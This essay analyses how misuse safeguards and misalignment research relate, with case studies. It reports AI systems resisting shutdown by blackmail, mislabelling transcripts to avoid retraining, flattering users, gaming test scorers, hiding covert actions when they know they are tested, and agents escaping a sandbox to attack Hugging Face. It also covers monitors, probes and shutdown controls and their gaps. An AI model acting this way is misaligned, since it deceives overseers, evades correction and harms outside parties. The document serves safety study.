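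The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. This closed roughly half the gap between a standard probe and the best possible one. A related experiment, which used AlphaEvolve to generate test attacks, ran into a standard alignment problem. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. The researchers had to change the scoring so that a missing answer counted as a failure.

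### Using probes to detect sabotage and lying

Probes have also become better at detecting misconduct by the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) tested them on sabotage and on deception that the model never put into words. The probes beat every text monitor that could see only the model's actions, and cost a fraction as much. They also worked without access to the model's written reasoning, which is useful because a model may hide misconduct by leaving it out of that reasoning.

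False alarms could still be a problem in real use, as they are for Gemini. *Telling FIBS* also points out a more basic limit, that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. If a coding agent knows that it never ran the tests but says it did, its internal state may differ from its words in a way the probe can detect. If the agent wrongly believes that the tests ran, there is no such difference to detect, and the user still gets a false report.

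*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies the same point to a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. It reviews earlier experiments in which probes performed very well, including one on a 70-billion-parameter model where they reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All of these results depended on the model knowingly saying something false. A model that sincerely thinks sabotage is justified might show no sign of inner conflict.

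A weapons probe has less of this weakness because it only has to recognise the subject of a conversation, and an expert can read the conversation afterwards to check the result. The techniques for building a probe that takes little compute therefore transfer well between the two uses, but a low score means something different in each. A low score from a good weapons probe suggests that the conversation is harmless, whereas a deception probe may give a low score only because the model believes what it says.

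### From content rules to covert actions

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method for training its reasoning models to follow its content policies. These models write out their thinking before they answer. First, a model is given the written policy and a prompt, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. A second model grades the results, and developers train the first model on the good ones with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has the policy. OpenAI says the method significantly improved on its earlier safety training.

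OpenAI applied a related idea to content labelling with its Safety Reasoner, which reads a policy as it classifies content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives scores for the two public versions on the company's 2022 moderation dataset. Both got an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. F1 falls when a classifier misses violations or raises false alarms. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger public version also outperformed GPT-5 on a benchmark with several policies, with 46.3% accuracy against 43.2%.

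These are modest leads, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported using deliberative alignment against misalignment. They replaced the content policy with principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In tests covering 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

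This is the most direct evidence that a method built for content rules can reduce misaligned behaviour. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the improvement may be smaller when a model thinks its work is real.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, at Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness raised its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 0% to about 7%. The scenario and model were different, so the 7% can't be used to correct OpenAI's 0.4%, but the result shows that a rate near zero can depend on the model recognising the test.

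Later work supports the general idea of teaching a model from its written rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the rules for the models' behaviour, then gave them the usual alignment training. The added first step substantially reduced misaligned actions by agents. Two models with identical alignment training could still end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different rules.

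*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is less encouraging. Researchers trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules and measured how it responded to 313 disguised harmful requests. The original model answered 8.1% of them harmfully, and the trained versions at most 1.4%. On a separate test, however, a judge found subtle misalignment in 15% to 40.5% of the trained models' answers, compared with 1% of the original's. In one agent scenario, two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outsider, while the original declined.

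The increase in subtle misalignment should be read cautiously, because the category included answers that the judge had tagged as politically sensitive and because no model showed egregious misalignment. Still, a team that measured only harmful answers would have reported an improvement and missed the change in other behaviour.

### Safety training in chats and behaviour in agents

Refusal training in conversations doesn't reliably carry over to agents. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training) found that after chat-style safety training, a model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it could act with tools.

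*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap that Anthropic found in Claude 4. Nearly all of that model family's training to avoid harm used conversations without tools. In tests where Claude acted as an agent in fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The researchers think it fell back on ideas about how AI systems behave that it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction. It was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

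Researchers first tried the obvious solution, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a different dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. The conversations involve no tools, and the AI has nothing at stake. Three million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of agent scenarios. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

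Chat training can improve an agent's behaviour if the conversations teach reasons that also apply to its work. Claude 4's training apparently didn't do enough of this. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training helped, even though the model never needed the tools. They don't think any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

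They also found that training on scenarios that closely resembled the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate audits. A lab that trained this way could make its own test less reliable without making the model much safer.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether removing bad behaviour from training data, as a moderator would remove bad posts, prevents misalignment. Researchers trained models on artificial records of agents at work, some of them written by a model instructed to misbehave. Models trained on the records without the harmful actions were still misaligned. Something else in the records carried the tendency, perhaps the choice of tools or the order of the steps, but the researchers couldn't say which.

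All the trained models got worse by similar amounts on standard safety tests for dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxic text and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. A lab therefore couldn't have used the standard tests to identify which model was the most dangerous to use as an agent.

Part of the trouble is that a refusal score doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within its authority. If a user asks an agent to tidy one folder and it also deletes a colleague's files, it has neither refused nor helped with a forbidden request, so the score doesn't count the deletion as a failure. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an agent by whether it did the task, stayed within its authority, and rejected control by an attacker.

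The same paper goes further and argues that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe if the input doesn't state what the agent may do. That seems too strong as a prediction about behaviour, given how much Kutasov and colleagues achieved with ordinary training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that 84% of the gains from safety training in agents survived later training to be more helpful. The study used legitimate requests that carried a risk of harm, which suggests that safety training can last when it covers the kind of work an agent does.

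### AI labellers that change their answers

Both kinds of team now depend on models to label text. OpenAI has used them for content moderation since 2023, and alignment researchers use them to find misconduct in long records of an agent's work. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a labelling model would mislabel text to avoid the consequences of a correct label.

The researchers gave each labeller 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The instructions involved either experiments meant to distress AI models or work on a surveillance system. The labeller only had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers then varied the sentence in the prompt that explained how the company would use the labels.

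When told in the prompt that a correct label would be used to train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusing, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8 the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, which is good evidence that the stated consequence caused the difference.

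In one case Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", then answered "compliant". This is a problem for Dave Willner's argument that alignment depends on sorting, because the model sorted the transcript correctly but reported the opposite.

The researchers next tried making the policy clearer, as a content moderator would. They specified that any refusal counts as not following instructions, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of cases it gave no usable label, mostly because it declined the task. Declining is much better than lying, since staff can see that a label is missing. But when the researchers restored the original policy and added an official option to abstain, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

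Models from other companies did better. Under the original policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabeled 1.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1%. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking because they chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Another company's model might make similar errors on other subjects.

Most content moderation probably doesn't give a model a comparable motive, since a labeller has little reason to protect a spammer. The risk is greater when a label would train another model, or perhaps when it would lead to a police report. Labs could check for this bias by changing the stated consequence and seeing whether the labels change. Leaving the consequence out is less effective, since Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time without it.

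The problem also appeared in a longer task. Lynch and colleagues asked an automated auditor to test a model over many steps and then label its behaviour. When a correct label would have removed a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled the behaviour in all 10 runs and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 10. GPT-5.4 made no such errors. One of the Opus 4.6 reports described the refusal accurately but still labelled it as compliance, so anyone who read only the labels would have missed the refusal.

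### What carries over and what does not

| Tool or method | Does it carry over? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors, including probes | Yes, in both directions | Deception probes depend on what the model believes |
| Systems that run cheap checks first and expensive ones when needed | Very likely, since the design doesn't depend on the subject | They save compute but don't make the labels more accurate |
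| Training on written policies and the reasons for them | Often | Models may recognise the tests, and other behaviour can get worse |
| Refusal training in ordinary chats | Unreliably | Agents can cause harm without ever facing a forbidden request |
| AI labellers | Yes, for most content | Some change a label to prevent a consequence they object to |
| Assurance about conduct that no rater can see | No | Nobody has a dependable set of correct answers |

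Assurance that a tool works against misuse doesn't carry over to misalignment, because misalignment is harder to test for. Testers can create a misuse case whenever they want by asking a forbidden question and having an expert check the answer, and they can repeat this thousands of times. To test for misalignment, researchers have to train a model to misbehave or put an ordinary model in a situation where it might misbehave. The trained model may not resemble one that became misaligned by accident, and the ordinary model may detect that it is being tested.

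Labs can keep adding tests as they discover new failures. After its models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic added a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules. The exercise should help detect the same fault in other models. It provides weaker evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet, and Anthropic says finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult.

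## Incidents that fell between teams

Experiments usually test one tool at a time, while a real failure can also reveal which team was watching and who could have stepped in. OpenAI's detailed published accounts of several of its own failures in 2025 and 2026 are some of the best evidence on whether dividing up safety work leaves gaps. But OpenAI chose what to include, and California has since sued the company over one of the incidents.

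### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April staff could see the problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

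OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked like an improvement together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up answers, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its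 tone and style than about flattery.

None of the launch tests measured flattery. Staff at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. People often enjoy being flattered, so a model could do better in such a trial by flattering them more.

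The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation of what he called a "personality bug" to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The comparison is fair because OpenAI changed how it built a product, got a result it didn't want, and went back to the old version.

The update was also a mild case of misalignment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model seeking people's approval by exploiting quirks in how they judge its answers, without improving them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this behaviour. Nobody had misused the model, and it didn't need a hidden plan to behave this way. Training rewarded approval, and the model learned to get it in a way its developers hadn't intended. The case was mild because the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the replies, so OpenAI found it within days.

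No user was breaking the rules, so a trust-and-safety team had no one to look for. Flattery wasn't among the severe harms that Preparedness tested for. The researchers who studied emotional reliance knew the most about the problem, but the launch process didn't require their tests. OpenAI didn't name the people who made the final decision, so the failure may have come from their judgement as much as from the division of work.

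Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. This brought several subjects that alignment researchers study into the launch review. OpenAI didn't say which team could block a launch.

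### Users in distress

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, and said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. The company already tested how models answered questions about suicide and health, but a test of single answers can miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. In its first account of the flattery, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

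More serious cases soon became public. In June 2025 the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's report on people whose mental health had deteriorated after long exchanges with a chatbot, which prompted Georgetown Law's brief. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, and other families later sued too. That October OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

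OpenAI had already committed in May to treating this as a safety problem, so the lawsuits can't be why it started. They probably gave it a strong reason to turn that general promise into specific tests.

Several teams were each responsible for part of the problem. Andrea Vallone's model policy team led the research on how a model should respond to someone in distress. Safety Systems handled evaluations and guardrails more generally. The platform safety teams could warn users or close their accounts, but neither step helps a person who has broken no rule and may be in danger. It is less clear who could delay a release if a new model did badly on the emotional-reliance tests.

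Product measurements can hide a user's dependence on a chatbot. If someone talked to ChatGPT for hours every night and rated its answers highly, a team that judged the model by ratings and usage would count that person as a success unless someone separately tested for dependence.

By late 2026, OpenAI's newsroom listed new protections for teenagers under the same "Safety" heading as a system for shutting down research models. The shared heading shows how broadly the company had come to define safety, but not which teams handled each project.

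### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents started before any launch. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that a research prototype it had never planned to release did most of the damage.

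OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately left notes for one another in a shared software service. The agents were mostly stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their notes were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents had already found the answer by cheating but kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't do.

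Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. So this was a misalignment problem that began before the incident, and OpenAI's training records contained part of its history.

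Product launch checks couldn't catch the incident because nothing was being launched, and the protections that customers' models run with weren't in place. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal setup and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents. It did not use them on these evaluations, where they were most needed, and nobody was required to do so. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what had happened.

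The written rules allowed this. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards during a model's development, regardless of release plans, only at the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes related failures during employees' limited use of a model built for long tasks. The existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. It published this account on 20 July, the day before it revealed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

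### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had several chances to notice the Hugging Face problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and linked it to the message board, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

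In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Security staff revoked the agents' access, closed the weaknesses they had found and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Treating the July outage as a security fault was sensible, because there were real weaknesses to fix. But someone who studied misalignment might have asked why agents on separate tasks were helping one another. Closing one route didn't remove that tendency. OpenAI hasn't said which team made the observation in May, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment researchers failed to pass on a warning or never received one.

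The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape because its culture put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation that linked the two events. OpenAI's reasons for missing the earlier signs may come out in court.

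If California is right, products weren't the only thing crowding out safety work, because the prototype had no customers or launch date. Pressure to keep research moving could have had the same effect.

### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored jobs one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

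Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the break-in. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The pause therefore doesn't clearly show how much the company would give up in response to an incident alone. Customers had little reason to notice either event, since the break-in hadn't affected ChatGPT's availability and the pause applied to training.

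The pause would have interrupted alignment experiments too, because they run on the same clusters. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it didn't say how many went to each.

Monitoring became much broader and used more compute. OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered (running models, as opposed to training them). This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised for superintelligence alignment in 2023, though someone adding up "safety compute" could easily combine the two. The added compute was for catching misaligned models, which isn't alignment research in the sense of finding out why they misbehave.

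OpenAI also began sending the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams at the same time. It expected those teams to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The company promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

The new arrangements were soon tested on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It isn't clear whether this alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

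OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access. It later introduced Control Room, the shutdown system listed in its newsroom, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

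### Reviews before any customer sees a model

In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out when a model has to pass a safety review. OpenAI now reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 summarises the main protections at each stage.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in closed environments | Containment and monitoring |
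| Employees' use | Everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide access for people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

Before employees can use a model outside the closed environment, OpenAI staff test whether it tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would act. OpenAI has extended its product safeguards to employees, who get the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. The alignment tests now come before the decision to allow internal use, which used to be made well before launch review.

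Trust-and-safety and alignment work overlap again after release, when AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people misusing models and for signs that a model itself is misaligned. This seems a sensible use of platform investigators' methods, because a pattern across hundreds of conversations may reveal misalignment that no single conversation does.

The Safety Advisory Group can review decisions at any stage. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the group settles disagreements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is better evidence than a written procedure, but the company didn't say who asked for the delays.

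Neither review covers models that never leave research. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was one, so its main safeguards under the new system would be containment and monitoring. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run would cover this case better, but the company described full safety cases as "aspirational" and was still working on a framework.

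### Whether the division of work was to blame

Putting everyone in one team wouldn't obviously have prevented these failures. A researcher on emotional reliance involved in the GPT-4o launch process might have supplied the missing test, but OpenAI's leaders could still have given more weight to the good user ratings. In the Hugging Face incident, a rule requiring a monitor for every test with tools would probably have helped more than reorganising the teams. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, can't have caused the break-in because it came afterwards, at the end of July.

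The division mattered because people knew about a problem but had no duty to act on it at the right moment. Launch checks come too late for a model that can do damage during training. Alignment researchers had studied how models cheat on tests for years, but their research could stop a training run only if someone had to use it when deciding whether to continue.

These cases don't show how often such gaps cause harm. They are well known because they embarrassed OpenAI or led to lawsuits, while a problem that two teams caught together would leave little public trace. They also all come from one company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with prompts. That suggests similar weaknesses at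 other companies, but it doesn't show how common they are.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The count also depends on what OpenAI regards as losing control and how hard it looks for such incidents. It now monitors far more of its research, so it could report more incidents next year even if its models behave better.

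## The argument over whether safeguards work reduces misalignment risk

In September 2025 Dave Orr advertised for machine-learning engineers and researchers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. He had taken over Anthropic's Safeguards team a few weeks earlier. Before that he worked at Google DeepMind, where he was Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment, according to Stanford Law School's *David Orr*. Commenters on his post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, briefly debated whether people who worry about misalignment should take such a job.

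Orr argued that the work had become urgent. Anthropic had just activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, in case the model could really help someone build a weapon, and classifiers and probes now checked every turn of every Opus conversation. He thought this was a hard modelling problem because a legitimate security engineer and a criminal may ask nearly the same thing. His staff had to combine the prompt, the response and what they knew about the account.

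One commenter replied that this work does much less to prevent an AI catastrophe than work on misalignment does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Misuse poses less risk than misalignment.
2. Misuse through a company's own service is much closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution.
3. Safeguards on that service prevent only a small part of all misuse, because criminals can also run stolen models or open-weight models, which anyone can download. The commenter put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and expected thieves to get hold of powerful models by default.
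4. Most misuse risk from companies' services comes from companies other than Anthropic, and Anthropic's safeguards probably won't help those companies. Misalignment research at Anthropic might.
5. So most people who could do the Safeguards job could do something better, such as reducing misalignment risk.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that the commenter didn't defend, which is that the same people could do either job.

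### How well the premises hold up

Nobody in the exchange debated whether misuse is the smaller risk. Orr agreed that alignment was "super important" and said no more on the point. Sam Bowman, who leads an alignment research group at Anthropic, was less sure than the commenter. In *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what Anthropic would have to get right for advanced AI to go well, he called it a recurring open question how much of the risk from models that aren't yet broadly superhuman comes from each of misuse, misalignment, and indirect routes such as research with harmful uses.

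The claim that misuse is nearly solved has held up for some subjects but not others. Anthropic's newer filters for chemical and biological weapons take little compute to run, and testers found no universal jailbreak. But Google's probes missed many cyberattack requests rewritten to avoid detection.

The point about open weights is mostly right, though a lag of 6 to 12 months is still useful. If a frontier model became able in January to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an open-weight model caught up between July and the following January, good safeguards at the frontier labs would deny attackers that help in the meantime. Bowman wanted developers to help governments strengthen outside defences, such as the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the delay would be valuable if somebody used it for that.

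The lag may also depend partly on safeguards. In a separate discussion of what would happen if the leading labs paused, Orr wrote that open-weight developers keep up largely by distilling frontier models. If so, staff who detect and block distillation could lengthen the lag, because a developer that depends on distillation falls behind when it loses access to a better model. But Orr thought cutting these developers off might force them to solve the hard problems themselves and make them more serious competitors later. Filters also don't help once someone has stolen the weights.

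### Whether other companies benefit

Orr responded to the claim about other companies by saying that Anthropic's decisions had meaningfully influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. He said its safeguards could help elsewhere through a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. Asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing the research behind its safeguards, he said it certainly planned to. This is one person's account, and he was trying to fill vacancies, but he had held a senior safety job at Google DeepMind.

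Holden Karnofsky, who had recently joined Anthropic, had made a fuller version of this argument that July in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that a frontier company can develop measures that reduce risk while staying competitive, and that rivals are then much more likely to adopt them. He compared this with campaigns for cage-free eggs, which got many food companies to make pledges because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half or more of those pledges. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party".

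Constitutional Classifiers, which he gave as an example, have since become much cheaper to run, so his condition about cost looks easier to meet. But he also believes many AI developers don't take the risks seriously. Those developers would gain the most from copying Anthropic, though they have little interest in doing it unless customers or regulators insist.

If every rival copied Anthropic's weapons filters, the direct result would be less misuse, so someone who cares mainly about misalignment needs another reason to think that work on safeguards helps.

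### The case for transfer

Another commenter thought the main case for working on safeguards at all was that the work could transfer to misalignment, both because the methods might carry over and because the "policy/politics" might. The comment doesn't elaborate on the politics, but one plausible version is that a company that has once held back a model because its filters weren't ready will find it easier to hold one back because of misalignment.

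The commenter had no strong view on how much one more person's safeguards work would transfer to misalignment. Still, it seemed reasonable to them that this work could help with misalignment about as much as somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, particularly if the person set out to build safeguards relevant to misalignment. The experiments with probes, monitors and written policies give this view some support with respect to methods.

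Yet the same commenter advised people who worry about misalignment to prefer the alignment science team unless they were unusually suited to safeguards work or had found an especially exciting project there. This need not contradict the commenter's earlier point, because the advice is for an individual choosing between two jobs, not for a company deciding whether to expand its Safeguards team.

### A model of the trade-off

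Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let one unit of alignment work be what a typical alignment researcher gets done in a year. A lab expands its safeguards work by $G$ units. Each of those units displaces $d$ units of alignment work that would otherwise have happened, and yields the equivalent of $t$ units of alignment work through transfer. The net effect on alignment is

$$Gt - Gd = G(t - d)$$

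Suppose $G = 40$ and $d = 0.25$, so the expansion removes 10 units of alignment work. If $t = 0.1$, transfer restores 4 units, for a net loss of 6. If $t = 0.4$, transfer restores 16 units, for a net gain of 6. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $t$ or $d$ at a real lab. Under this formula, whether the effect on alignment is good or bad depends on whether $t$ is larger than $d$, and the size of the Safeguards team affects only how large the effect is.

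If a researcher could join either team, and the alignment team would leave the position empty without her, then her joining Safeguards removes a full unit of alignment work, so $d = 1$. Even if $t$ were 0.9, alignment would lose a tenth of a unit. This is the case where the commenter's advice is clearly right.

If the alignment team would instead hire someone 80% as productive, her choice loses only 0.2 units, and a $t$ of 0.4 would justify joining Safeguards. For an engineer who would otherwise improve a shopping site's recommendations, $d$ is close to zero, so almost any transfer is a gain. Orr's advertisement said that applicants needed no particular safety experience, so he was at least open to hiring such engineers.

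Most of the sceptical commenter's premises do not concern $t$ or $d$. Whether misuse is the smaller risk, whether criminals can switch to open weights and whether rivals will copy a filter all affect how valuable safeguards are for preventing misuse. Somebody could accept all of these premises and still think that safeguards work reduces misalignment risk, if they believed that the methods transfer well and that the staff would not otherwise have done alignment research. Somebody who thinks misuse is a very large risk might want the 40 units of safeguards even if alignment ends up 6 units worse off.

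The assumption that the same people could do either job is about $d$. Whether a monitor built to watch users can catch a misbehaving model is about $t$, as is most of the argument that safeguards work serves as practice.

A single value of $t$ leaves out some variation. The engineer who builds a lab's first probe probably learns more that is useful for alignment than the engineer who maintains its fifth. If $t$ were 0.4 for the first 10 units and 0.1 for the remaining 30, transfer would return 7 units, and alignment would have a net loss of 3 from the expansion. If the same lab had stopped after 10 units, alignment would have had a net gain. The best research is therefore weak evidence about how much transfers from a large team that mostly runs existing filters.

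### Practice at meeting a standard

In *The Checklist*, Bowman treated protection against users and protection against the model as a single project. He wanted safeguards that would keep Anthropic's models from causing serious harm "even if they are trying to cause serious harm". These would include automated monitoring, human spot checks and automated red teaming. Experts would also build small misaligned models and test whether these could get past the defences. He thought such work might matter as much for near-term safety as more conventional alignment research, largely because progress on the worst case seemed easier to measure.

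On this view, stopping bioterrorists is an early test of skills that a lab will need later. Bowman expected Anthropic to rely heavily on monitoring to meet the first demanding deployment standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the standard Orr's team was working under a year later. The team had to build a safeguard, show that it worked and keep it running on a product that customers were using. For more capable models, Bowman expected Anthropic to need a safety case, a report setting out the evidence that a system is safe in its circumstances. Staff who have defended a filter to sceptical reviewers should be better at writing one than people who have only published papers.

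He also hoped that if Anthropic demonstrably met the safety standard while staying near the frontier, others would find it harder to claim that the standard was commercially impractical.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers some support in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects AI safety to take several imperfect layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure, before and after deployment, rather than one brilliant idea. He also doubts there will be a clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. If he is right, labs won't have time for automated researchers to solve alignment before anyone needs working safeguards.

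A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog compares the approach to the bumpers in a bowling lane, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would build many largely independent ways to detect a misaligned model, including monitoring after deployment, and correct course when they found one. The essay expresses optimism that this could remove nearly all the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned agents of roughly human-expert ability the chance to do severe harm. But the approach depends on the defences failing independently. A model that can tell when it is being tested might pass both an audit and a red-team exercise for that same reason.

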